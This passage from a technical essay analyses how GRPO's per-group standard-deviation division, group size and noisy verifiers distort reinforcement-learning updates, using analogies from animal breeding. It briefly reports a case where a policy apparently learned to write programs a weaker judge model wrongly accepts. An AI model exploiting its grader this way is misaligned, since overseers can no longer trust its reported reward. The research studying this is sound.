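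In groups of three, the division also only rescales the update, because the standard deviation is √2/3 whether a mixed group contains one success or two. The difficulty bias starts at a group size of four, where the standard deviation is 0.43 with one success and 0.5 with two. It is still modest at a group size of eight, where a gain in success rate at p = 0.05 counts 1.33 times as much as the same gain at p = 0.5, compared with 2.3 times in the large-group limit. Increasing the small constant that implementations add to the denominator also weakens the bias.

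### Graded rewards

The proof by Wu and colleagues covers only right-or-wrong rewards. With graded rewards, such as a reward model's score or the fraction of tests a program passes, standardizing a pair keeps which answer scored higher but discards the margin, so an answer that often wins narrowly can displace one with a higher average reward. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) likewise finds that groups of two turn GRPO's rewards into preferences between pairs of answers.

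Suppose the model has two strategies for a prompt. Strategy A always earns 0.6. Strategy B earns 0.7 in 60% of cases and nothing otherwise, so its average is only 0.42. When a pair contains one answer of each kind, B's expected standardized advantage is

0.6 × (+1) + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2

Pairs with two answers of the same kind have no net effect on the choice between A and B. Training therefore shifts towards B, and the average reward falls from 0.6 to 0.42. With mean-centred advantages, B gets half the difference between the rewards, which is +0.05 when it wins and −0.30 when it loses:

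0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × (−0.30) = −0.09

Training now shifts towards A. The same disagreement arose in Die4, where the threshold with the best average differed from the one with the best median. B has the higher median here, so truncation selection that kept the top half would also choose it. Like the tournament, standardized pairs have no fixed target. If a model had to choose among the three Die4 thresholds, each one's expected advantage would match its growth rate in Goschin's tournaments, and training could cycle among them.

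Larger groups weaken this preference for B. When both strategies are common in a large group, one answer hardly affects the standard deviation, so every answer's reward is divided by nearly the same number and A gains because its average reward is higher. B still gains when it is rare. If a group has a single B among identical A's, B's advantage is +√(G − 1) when it wins and −√(G − 1) when it loses, whatever the margin, and it wins more often than it loses. The two strategies therefore coexist in groups of four or more. Training would settle on the mixture where their expected advantages are equal, ignoring clipping and any penalty for moving away from the reference model.

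| Group size | Share of B with division | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 100% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.49 |
| 8 | 19% | 0.57 |
| 16 | 8% | 0.59 |
| Very large | 0% | 0.60 |

Without the division, A wins at every group size. Group size therefore has opposite effects on the two distortions. Pairs remove the difficulty bias when rewards are right-or-wrong, but when rewards are graded, the division distorts the choice within a prompt most in pairs.

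### Forecasts of chance events

In the example with A and B, chance affects each answer's reward separately. Sometimes a single random event affects the rewards of the whole group. If a model makes eight forecasts of whether it will rain tomorrow, all eight are scored against the same weather, so a larger group does not average out the randomness.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward. In a simulation, they gave a minimal model questions from 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and let it answer with any percentage from 1 to 99. They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in groups of four to predict whether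 suppressing a given gene had strongly affected a given pattern of gene activity in cells in real laboratory experiments.

The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Algorithm | Simulation | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
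| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

In the simulation, GRPO drove every forecast to 99% if the true probability was above one half and to 1% if it was below. All four algorithms predicted the more likely outcome about equally well, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Even very strict clipping made no difference in the simulation.

For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model forecasts 0.7 once and 0.9 once. If the event occurs, 0.9 scores 0.25 more than 0.7, because log 0.9 − log 0.7 = 0.25. If it does not, 0.9 scores 1.10 less. The expected difference is 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 = −0.15, so 0.7 scores better on average. Standardization gives the higher-scoring forecast +1 and the other −1, whatever the margin, so the overconfident forecast of 0.9 gets +1 70% of the time and does better on average. By the same reasoning, a forecast of 0.99 does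 better than 0.9 after standardization.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, give a formula for the large-group case with any number of outcomes. Let q be the true probability of an outcome and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards if that outcome occurs. Apart from the small constant in the denominator, GRPO's update points towards forecasts proportional to

q / σ

Forecasts that cluster around 0.7 earn similar rewards when the event occurs and more widely spread ones when it does not. The division therefore shrinks the penalty for a surprise. If the forecasts lie very close together, both the logarithmic score and the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error of the forecast, give a simple result for yes-or-no events:

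odds of the target = true odds × odds of the current forecast

A correct forecast of 0.7 has odds of 7 to 3, so the target has odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of 0.84. As the forecasts rise towards this target, the target rises too, until the forecasts reach the highest probability the model can output.

Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias when they computed advantages for groups of 1,000, so the bias does not depend on small groups. Ye and colleagues show that, with more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. They leave the division out because it worsened the forecasts' scores and hardly changed accuracy. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) omits it for the same reason.

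### When an answer affects the rewards of its group

Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation leaves expected reward as the objective, as long as an answer does not affect the rewards of the other answers in its group. This condition held in every case so far. Trainers who want varied answers often break it, for instance by adding a bonus for each answer that differs from the rest.

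*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves what mean-centring does to such rewards. To raise the average reward of the group, training should credit each answer with

its own reward + its effect on the others' rewards

Up to a constant factor, the average mean-centred update instead credits it with

its own reward − (1/(G − 1)) × its effect on the others' rewards

An answer that raises the others' rewards also raises the mean that GRPO subtracts from its own reward. The paper compares this to selection in small populations, where an animal can gain by harming its rivals because only relative success counts. Biologists call this behaviour spite. This penalty for helping shrinks as the group grows, but even in a large group the answer gets no credit for helping the others.

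Suppose two answers are equally good and the trainer adds a bonus of 0.5 to each if they differ. Both rewards rise by 0.5, the mean rises by 0.5, and both advantages remain zero. A group of two is therefore completely blind to the bonus, with or without the division. For any bonus that depends on symmetric comparisons between pairs of answers, the fraction that survives mean-centring is

(G − 2) / (2(G − 1))

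This fraction is one third at G = 4 and three sevenths at G = 8, and it stays below one half at every group size. A trainer can compensate by multiplying the bonus by 3 at G = 4 or by 7/3 at G = 8, but no multiplier helps at G = 2.

The researchers tested the theory on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. Each answer's reward was twice the share of that country's respondents who chose it, minus the share of the other answers in the group that matched it. The average reward is highest when the model reproduces the country's distribution. In a group of two, both answers get the same penalty for matching, which cancels, so the theory predicted that the model would always give the most popular answer.

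The training runs confirmed this. With mean-centred pairs, the model gave the same answer in at least 90% of its samples on 97% of the test items. The table gives the squared distance from the real distribution after 200 steps. Before training, this distance was 0.197. The corrected version credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward.

| Advantage | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
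|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, standardized | 0.508 | 0.207 | not run |
| GRPO, mean-centred | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Corrected | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

Removing the division hardly helped, so most of the error came from mean-centring. A run that replaced the group mean with a baseline independent of the group supports this conclusion. It ended at 0.131, much better than GRPO with pairs. It was still worse than the corrected version because it ignores an answer's effect on the others.

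Increasing the weight of a diversity bonus can even reduce diversity. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* also tested open-ended writing with a reward of quality × (1 + λ × distance), where distance measures how much an answer differs from the others. In a pair, the mean-centred advantage is half the difference in quality multiplied by (1 + λ × distance). A larger λ therefore only strengthens the preference for the better answer, most of all in pairs whose answers differ most. The untrained model gave an average of 4.33 distinct answers in ten tries. After training with pairs, this fell to 3.19 at λ = 1 and 2.65 at λ = 2.

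The division also changes the outcome in larger groups. The researchers calculated the size of this change for a small task where the model chose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. The group's average reward is highest when the model picks the best option 54% of the time. The table shows how often a model trained with GRPO would pick it once training settled.

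| Group size | Mean-centred | Standardized |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 88% | 69% |
| 6 | 81% | 81% |
| 8 | 79% | 71% |

In this task, dividing by the standard deviation happens to move training closer to the optimum at group sizes of four and eight, but makes almost no difference at six. On the survey questions, it slightly increased the error at both group sizes tested. A trainer therefore can't rely on it to offset the effect of mean-centring.

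## Noise in the reward when the group is small

Breeders can measure an animal's performance but not its genetic merit, and GRPO likewise uses only the grader's reward. Graders make mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of them. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

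### Heritability within a group

Each answer's reward can be written as

reward = true quality + error

If the error averages zero and is unrelated to quality, the two variances add up to the variance of the reward. The within-group heritability is the share due to quality:

h² = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Heritability depends on the prompt and the grader, but not on group size. With the same reward model, it can be high on a prompt whose answers range from very poor to excellent and low on a prompt whose answers are all decent.

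The improvement in quality from one round of selection is the covariance between advantage and quality. With mean-centred advantages, this is the variance of quality times (G − 1)/G, so error has no effect on the average. With standardized advantages in a large group, it is

gain in quality = variance of quality / standard deviation of reward = h × standard deviation of quality

where h is the square root of the heritability. Breeders use the same formula and call h the accuracy of selection.

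### Two groups with identical advantages

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages average 1, unless all rewards in the group are equal. Roughly a share h² of their total reflects quality, and the rest reflects error. When the answers hardly differ in quality, the total stays the same, but nearly all of it is error.

Suppose a reward model scores four answers to one prompt 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72, and four answers to another 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The standard deviations are 0.0071 and 0.283. In both groups, the standardized advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41.

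If the error has a standard deviation of 0.01, four equally good answers would have an average spread of 0.008 from error alone. The first group's spread is smaller than that, so its rewards are no evidence that its answers differ in quality. In the second group, error accounts for only about a thousandth of the variance. Mean-centred advantages preserve this difference between the groups, giving the top answer +0.01 in the first and +0.40 in the second.

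Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, warns that nearly identical rewards can lead to disproportionately large advantages. These advantages are large only relative to the differences in reward, because no advantage can exceed √(G − 1). The small constant in the denominator does little to reduce them, since a constant of 0.0001 would shrink the first group's advantages by 1.4%.

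### Wrong verdicts

Right-or-wrong rewards cannot be nearly identical, so error affects them differently. A checker has a false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and a false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a correct one. What matters most is how much likelier a correct answer is to earn the reward than a wrong one:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

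Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 0.90 for the rule-based checker on MATH-500 and 0.50 for the language model. If the true success rate is p, the checker accepts a fraction a = false-positive rate + J × p of all answers, and the heritability is

h² = J² × p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a))

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that in a large group, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/√(a(1 − a)). With a perfect checker, the gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The ratio of the first gap to the second is h, so checker errors reduce GRPO's expected update to a fraction h of its size with a perfect checker. Mean-centred updates shrink to a fraction J on every prompt.

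In groups of two, GRPO only doubles the mean-centred advantages, so its expected update is also a fraction J of the one a perfect checker would produce. The table compares these two updates at the same group size, assuming that the checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, so J = 0.8.

| Success rate | Heritability | Update kept at G = 2 | At G = 8 | In a very large group |
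|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.25 | 80% | 72% | 50% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.07 | 80% | 71% | 26% |

Reward errors inflate the standard deviation on very hard and very easy prompts. In large groups, this cancels much of the extra weight these prompts would otherwise get from dividing by the standard deviation. Small groups give these prompts less extra weight, so the errors remove less of it.

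Errors also create updates where there should be none. If the model never solves a prompt, a perfect checker gives every answer the same reward, so no group produces an update. With a false-positive rate of 10%, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one rewarded answer, as do 99.9% of groups of 64. The heritability on such a prompt is zero, so these updates consist entirely of error. A lone false success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65.

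### Predictions from research on noisy selection

Miller and Goldberg (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, extended the theory of tournaments to noisy measurements. In the notation used here, their result is

gain in quality per generation = selection intensity × h × standard deviation of quality

The formula accurately predicted how fast a genetic algorithm solved the all-ones problem that Cantú-Paz also used. It implies that larger tournaments can make up for noise. The 65% rise in intensity between 8 candidates and 64 can offset a fall in heritability from 1 to 0.37, while GRPO's rise of about 9% can offset only a fall from 1 to 0.83. The theory therefore predicts that larger groups recover little of the signal GRPO loses to noise, and that more steps or a higher learning rate would be needed to make up the rest.

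A larger group does reduce the random scatter of the update, but so do more prompts. Suppose that the parameter directions of different answers are equally long and unrelated. With N answers in the whole batch, the variance of a mean-centred update relative to its squared signal is then proportional to

(1 / (N × h²)) × G / (G − 1)

Halving the heritability doubles the number of answers needed for an equally reliable update. That number also includes a factor for group size, which is 2 for pairs, 1.14 for groups of eight and nearly 1 for groups of 64. Beyond about eight answers per group, it therefore makes little difference whether the extra answers come from larger groups or from more prompts.

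The trainer could also score each answer several times. Goschin and colleagues describe this as a common response to noise in evolutionary computation, one that reduces the noise but never eliminates it. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, asked whether a fixed budget is better used to measure candidates more carefully or to test more of them. Their analysis showed that testing more candidates less carefully can make the search more efficient, and a case study on aligning digital images supported this.

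The answer for GRPO depends on costs. Averaging m independent scores raises the heritability to m × h² / (1 + (m − 1) × h²), for example from 0.25 to 0.57 with four scores. Under the same assumptions as before, the number of scores per answer that gives the most reliable update for a fixed budget is

best m = √((cost of writing an answer / cost of scoring it) × (1 − h²) / h²)

One score per answer is best if writing and scoring take the same compute and the heritability is 0.5, but five or six are best if writing takes ten times as much compute as scoring and the heritability is 0.25. Long reasoning answers take a lot of compute to write, so repeated scoring looks more useful in GRPO than in many genetic algorithms. But it only helps if the errors are independent. A rule-based checker returns the same verdict every time, and scoring with several models may add less information than expected.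 Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Arnold and Beyer studied noise in evolution strategies, which mutate a list of numbers, select the best few offspring and average them to form the next parent. In their analyses of a simple bowl-shaped function, averaging cancelled much of the harmful part of the mutations, so the algorithm could take larger steps. Larger steps made differences in quality between offspring easier to distinguish from noise. GRPO averages over all the answers in a batch, often several hundred or more, so by analogy it should tolerate considerable random error. The analogy also suggests sampling more varied answers when the grader is noisy.

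### Training with wrong verdicts

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs with groups of eight answers. They flipped the verdicts at random, independently for each answer, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training | Share of the error-free gain |
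|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | 73% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | Accuracy collapsed |

The share of the gain that survives is roughly J. At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives because they lowered heritability more. At a success rate of 12.8%, heritability is 0.27 with the false negatives and only 0.05 with the false positives, because there are many more wrong answers for the checker to accept than correct ones for it to reject. For groups of eight, the calculation behind the earlier table predicts that the first update keeps 33% of its size with the false negatives and 27% with the false positives. This comparison is rough because it treats all problems as equally hard and covers only the start of training, but it correctly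 predicts that false positives do more damage.

Rad and colleagues warn practitioners that false positives are especially dangerous. For random errors, the heritability formula suggests this is true only when the model fails more often than it succeeds. At a success rate of 87.2%, the heritabilities under false positives and false negatives swap values.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied which test results were flipped together. They trained two models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, using groups of 16 and batches of 48 prompts. The reward was the fraction of tests passed, with a penalty for answers that lacked a code block. In each noisy setting, they flipped an average of 10% of the test results. The table shows the best reward on 90 validation problems, measured without noise.

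| Flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping the rewards of a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 10% of groups, the expected update keeps 80% of its size on every prompt, and groups whose answers all have the same reward still produce no update. Flipping single answers changes the ranking within a group and can also make a group with equal rewards produce an update. If each answer has a 10% chance of being flipped, a group of 16 in which every answer passes all the tests becomes mixed 81% of the time. Such groups are probably common late in training, when the models pass nearly 90% of the tests, so the updates they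 produce may explain much of the difference. The evidence is limited, because the settings with flips of single answers or results had only one or two runs each.

The best reward of Qwen3 8B fell by 2 points when the rate of whole-group flips was 30%, by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. At 50%, the test results carried no information on average, but Qwen3 8B still ended above the untrained model. The penalty for a missing code block was never flipped, so the model could still learn to include one.

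*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compared GRPO with picking a single winner. GRPO trained OLMo-2 1B on grade-school mathematics, with groups of eight and 32 prompts per step. The same noisy checker also chose the best of 32 answers from the untrained model. The table shows how much of the possible gain each method kept despite the noise. Each GRPO setting had two runs, and the results at 30% come from a different set of questions and an earlier training step.

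| Verdicts flipped | GRPO | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% and 106% | 57% |
| 30% | 61% and 83% | 14% |

Picking a winner was far more sensitive because a single wrong verdict can decide the outcome. Hou attributes GRPO's tolerance partly to its division by the group's standard deviation. Flipping rewards with probability ε turns the expected reward into (1 − 2ε) × correctness + ε, and Hou argues that standardization removes the constant and the scale factor. This argument fails because the flips rescale only the expected rewards. The actual rewards are still 0 or 1, and their standard deviation does not shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ε. At a success rate of 0.5 it stays the same, so the expected gap between correct and wrong answers still shrinks after the division.

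A simpler explanation is that one of the two error-free runs was close to its plateau after 80 steps. Once a model has nearly stopped improving, one that learns more slowly has time to catch up. This matches Rad and colleagues' prediction that, for J above zero, errors affect the speed of learning but not its end point.

A penalty for moving away from the reference model changes that prediction. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove that, with this penalty, a noisy checker makes the final success rate strictly lower, because the checker's errors weaken the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered results in those experiments by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The runs also omitted clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

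*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* tested noise on hard prompts, where heritability is lowest, by flipping the rewards of some of them. This lowered the scores of both GRPO and a variant that gives hard prompts more weight. The variant still averaged slightly higher, 44.1 against 43.5, so the extra weight did no net harm at this level of noise.

### Noise and group size have not been varied together

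None of these experiments varied both noise and group size. Hou used groups of eight throughout, as did Rad and colleagues, and Plesner and colleagues used groups of 16. Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between correlated errors and group size as unexplored. This leaves untested the prediction that group size hardly matters for random error when the total number of answers is fixed.

Some studies varied group size without changing the noise already in their rewards. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a learned model of preferences and measured how often judges preferred the trained model's answers, after correcting for length. Groups of two scored 7 to 9 points lower than groups of eight, and groups of four scored 2 to 3 points lower. Groups of 16 did little better than groups of eight. But this method also has a controller, absent from ordinary GRPO, that uses the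 variance within each group to control training. The paper attributes the failure at G = 2 to poor estimates of that variance. Lian also found steadier training and higher accuracy with larger groups, but did not separate the effect of noise.

An experiment on image generation comes closer to changing heritability directly. Image models start from random noise, and some noise leads to better pictures regardless of how good the model is. *MixGRPO* (2025) gave all the images in a group the same starting noise, much as a breeder might raise siblings in the same pasture. The score from one reward model rose from 0.342 to 0.367, and two other measures also improved. This fits the theory, although the paper also credits the change with making the model exploit flaws in the reward less.

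### When errors average out across prompts

Averaging over many prompts removes most of the scatter caused by independent random errors. Using 128 prompts per step reduces the scatter elevenfold, and averaging over 100 steps in which the model changes little reduces it by another factor of 10. However, averaging does not restore the signal lost to wrong verdicts, so the expected update remains smaller by a factor of h or J, however many prompts the batch contains.

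Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, challenges the assumption of independence. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 24,998 mathematics problems eight times each, and the checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within groups. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers then count as

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent ones. Part of the correlation may simply reflect that some problems are harder to check or to solve than others, as Xin acknowledges.

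The figure of 1.7 describes how well one group can be used to estimate the checker's error rate, not how noisy an update is. An error that shifts every reward in a group by the same amount disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean, just as a shared pasture does not affect comparisons between siblings. If a checker cannot read square roots and rejects every correct answer to a prompt, all the answers in the group get the same reward, so the prompt adds neither signal nor noise to the update. Xin also compared four versions of a rule-based checker and found that any two of them disagreed about the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups.

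Errors that push in the same direction on many prompts are more serious. Suppose a bias is one-twentieth as large as the random error in a single group. Averaging over 100 steps of 128 prompts reduces the random error by a factor of 113 but does not reduce the bias, so the bias is then more than five times as large as the remaining random error.

Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with the smaller Qwen3 4B as the judge of whether each program would pass its tests. Validation reward peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. When random noise inverted 40% of groups, the peak was 0.817. The experiment cannot show which of the judge's errors were responsible, because there was only one run and the judge was not measured on a fixed set of programs. But the widening gap between validation reward and the judge's scores is what one would expect if the model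 had learned to produce programs that the judge wrongly accepts.

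## Training runs without the division, or with a batch-wide one

Dairy herds differ in both the average and the spread of their cows' milk yields. *Heterogeneity of variance and its implications on dairy cattle breeding* (Muasya, Ilatsia and colleagues, 2007) sorted 116 Holstein-Friesian herds into three environments by the level and spread of their yields. The standard deviation of yield was about 840 kg in the least variable environment and 1,490 kg in the most variable. If yields are normally distributed, 9% of cows in the most variable herds beat their herd's average by at least 2,000 kg, against 0.9% in the least variable. A breeder who ranks cows by their deviation from the herd mean will therefore choose mostly from the variable herds.

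Mean-centred advantages favour variable groups in the same way, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation reduces that preference. For cows, the division can overcorrect. Muasya and colleagues' variance estimates imply a heritability of 0.16 in the least variable environment and 0.31 in the most variable. A cow one standard deviation above her herd's average is genetically about 130 kg better than average in the least variable environment and 460 kg better in the most variable, but the division gives both cows the same score. That is appropriate if better feeding only magnifies the effects of the same genes, but not if the variable herds contain more genetically varied cows.

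### Shrinking a herd's variance toward the average

A small herd's standard deviation is also a poor estimate, because a few unusual cows can change it a lot. *Development of genetic evaluation for milk production traits of Holsteins in Japan* describes several remedies for unequal variances. An early one was to analyse the logarithm of the yield, but according to *Inference about multiplicative heteroskedastic components of variance*, this leaves more residual variation in the herds with the lowest yields. Later methods used empirical Bayes, which estimates each herd's variance partly from its own records and partly from other herds'. This pulls the estimate toward the pooled value (shrinkage), and does so more strongly when the herd has fewer records.

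The same idea applied to GRPO would give

scale = w × group's own standard deviation + (1 − w) × pooled standard deviation

where w is between 0 and 1. To see how w should depend on group size, suppose that rewards are normally distributed and that the true standard deviations of different prompts vary by 30% around their average. The pooled value is then typically wrong by 30%, however large the groups are. The error of a group's own standard deviation shrinks as the group grows. If the two errors are independent, the best w is the pooled value's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors.

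| Group size | Error of the group's own value | Error of the pooled value | Best w | Error with the best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42% | 30% | 0.34 | 24% |
| 8 | 27% | 30% | 0.55 | 20% |
| 16 | 18% | 30% | 0.73 | 16% |
| 64 | 9% | 30% | 0.92 | 9% |

A pooled or shrunken scale should therefore work better than a per-group one most clearly in small groups. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that PPO often trains more stably when it computes the mean and standard deviation of the advantages over a large batch.

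How much unequal variances matter depends on how many groups the final decision averages over. *Inference about multiplicative heteroskedastic components of variance* cites Hill's 1984 work and later studies for the view that unequal variances are likely to distort the evaluation of cows more than that of bulls. One reason is that a bull's daughters usually live in many herds, so errors in individual herds' scales partly cancel. A GRPO update resembles the bull's evaluation because it pools many prompts. Random errors in individual groups' scales mostly average out, but a consistent bias towards certain prompts does not.

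### With right-or-wrong rewards, small groups hide the difference

The table assumes normally distributed rewards, and the prediction reverses when rewards are 0 or 1. In a group that contains both values, the standard deviation s lies between √(G − 1)/G and 0.5, so the divisor can vary only a little when the group is small.

One way to measure the difference is to write the advantages of all the answers in a batch as one long list, once with the division and once without. The cosine similarity of the two lists is 1 if one is an exact multiple of the other. Working it out gives

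cosine similarity = average of s / root mean square of s

over the groups with mixed rewards. If s always lies between a and b, the similarity cannot fall below 2√(ab)/(a + b), whatever the difficulty of the prompts.

| Group size | Smallest s in a mixed group | Lowest possible similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.979 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.938 |
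| 64 | 0.12 | 0.798 |

A batch-wide divisor scales every mean-centred advantage in the batch equally, so the table also applies when comparing per-group with batch-wide scaling. In groups of eight, all three methods weight the answers in almost the same proportions. The remaining difference consistently favours very hard and very easy prompts, so it could add up over hundreds of steps. But if two runs with groups of eight and right-or-wrong rewards produce very different results, the size of the steps or some other change to the algorithm is a more likely cause than the relative weights.

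### Dr. GRPO's two changes, separately

Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO's two changes together by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on competition mathematics with rewards of 0 and 1. The main benefit was that answers, especially wrong ones, were shorter, with similar reasoning performance. The change to the length division probably caused most of the shortening, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales long and short answers in a group by the same factor.

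Hou made the two changes one at a time, training OLMo-2 1B on grade-school mathematics with groups of eight and right-or-wrong rewards. One variant divided by a constant instead of the length, and Dr. GRPO also dropped the division by the standard deviation. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO solved 52.9% and 54.4% of the validation problems in two runs, and standard GRPO solved 52.6% in one. Hou tested four variants, including one that divides by the group's mean reward, and their two-run averages ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%. Dr. GRPO's was the highest, so dropping the standard deviation after the length change gained at most four points. Two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points, and Hou concludes that these choices matter little at this scale.

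### Batch-wide scaling in REINFORCE++

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued for a batch-wide standard deviation in *REINFORCE++*. They argued that with groups of four or eight, the group's own standard deviation is too noisy, and that advantages explode when it approaches zero. That estimate is noisy, but no standardized advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in a group of G answers, or 2.65 in a group of eight. They also argued that GRPO overfits because it rewards answers for scoring higher than other answers to the same prompt.

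The table shows their main comparisons with GRPO. The chat score comes from models trained with a reward model, and the other scores from models trained with automatic checks.

| Test | REINFORCE++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 62.1 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| AMC 2023, competition mathematics | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
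| Mathematics with Python tools | 24.1 | 22.6 |

Each of these comparisons changes something besides the divisor. In the chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, REINFORCE++ sampled one answer per prompt and GRPO sampled four. On the puzzles and the three tests below them, REINFORCE++ subtracted the mean of the whole batch instead of the group's mean. In the experiment that trained Qwen2.5 7B to use Python tools, a version of REINFORCE++ subtracted the group mean, but its penalty for moving away from the reference model differed from GRPO's.

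The chat experiment also included RLOO with groups of four, which scored 44.6, 2.2 points below GRPO. RLOO subtracts a mean taken over responses to the same prompt but does not divide, so this comparison comes closest to testing the division with graded rewards. It is not a clean test either, because RLOO usually differs from GRPO in how it applies the penalty for leaving the reference model. GRPO's reward and its distance from the reference model both rose quickly. Hu and colleagues interpret this as exploiting the reward model, but larger steps could also make both rise faster.

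After training on only 30 competition problems, GRPO solved 95.0% of them and REINFORCE++ 71.0%. On the next year's competition, GRPO solved 0.0% in one try and 0.4% in 16 tries, while REINFORCE++ solved 2.5% and 40.0%. GRPO appears to have overfit severely, but it had also learned the training problems within a few steps. Comparing the models at points where they solved the same share of the training problems would show whether REINFORCE++ generalizes better or had learned less of the training set.

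### Two kinds of batch-wide standard deviation

A trainer can compute a batch-wide standard deviation from the raw rewards or from the mean-centred advantages, as REINFORCE++ does when it subtracts group means. The two standard deviations can differ greatly. Suppose 45% of the groups in a batch are entirely correct, 45% are entirely wrong and 10% are evenly split. The raw rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so answers in the split groups get advantages of +1 and −1, as they would in GRPO. The mean-centred advantages are zero in 90% of the groups, so their standard deviation is only 0.16, and answers in the split groups get +3.2 and −3.2.

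A batch-wide divisor can therefore amplify advantages more than GRPO does. The divisor also shrinks as the model masters its training data, which in effect raises the learning rate. If the model's success rate on that data rises from 50% to 95%, the standard deviation of the raw rewards falls from 0.5 to 0.22, so dividing by it amplifies advantages more than twice as much as before. At a success rate of 99%, the standard deviation is 0.10.

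This may explain a result from Zihe Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, with groups of eight, 128 prompts per step and a learning rate of one millionth. On easy problems, training was more stable and more accurate when they didn't divide by the batch-wide standard deviation. On hard problems, removing it made little difference. They attribute the instability to a tiny denominator that inflates the gradients, and compare it to GRPO's difficulty bias. But GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, that never falls below 0.33, so it cannot inflate an advantage more than about threefold.

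*Tricks or Traps?* then subtracted the group mean in every run and compared the two divisors. The batch-wide standard deviation gave higher accuracy at both model sizes, which the paper attributes to smaller gradients that made updates less excessive. A lower learning rate might have the same effect. Hu and colleagues cite the paper as third-party validation of their method, but Jian Hu co-wrote both papers.

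They also cite DLER, a study that cut off answers over a length limit during training. Accuracy declined with per-group scaling but remained stable with batch-wide scaling. A cut-off answer might have been correct if finished, so the limit adds errors to the reward. Per-group scaling amplifies these errors on easy prompts.

### Larger runs find little difference

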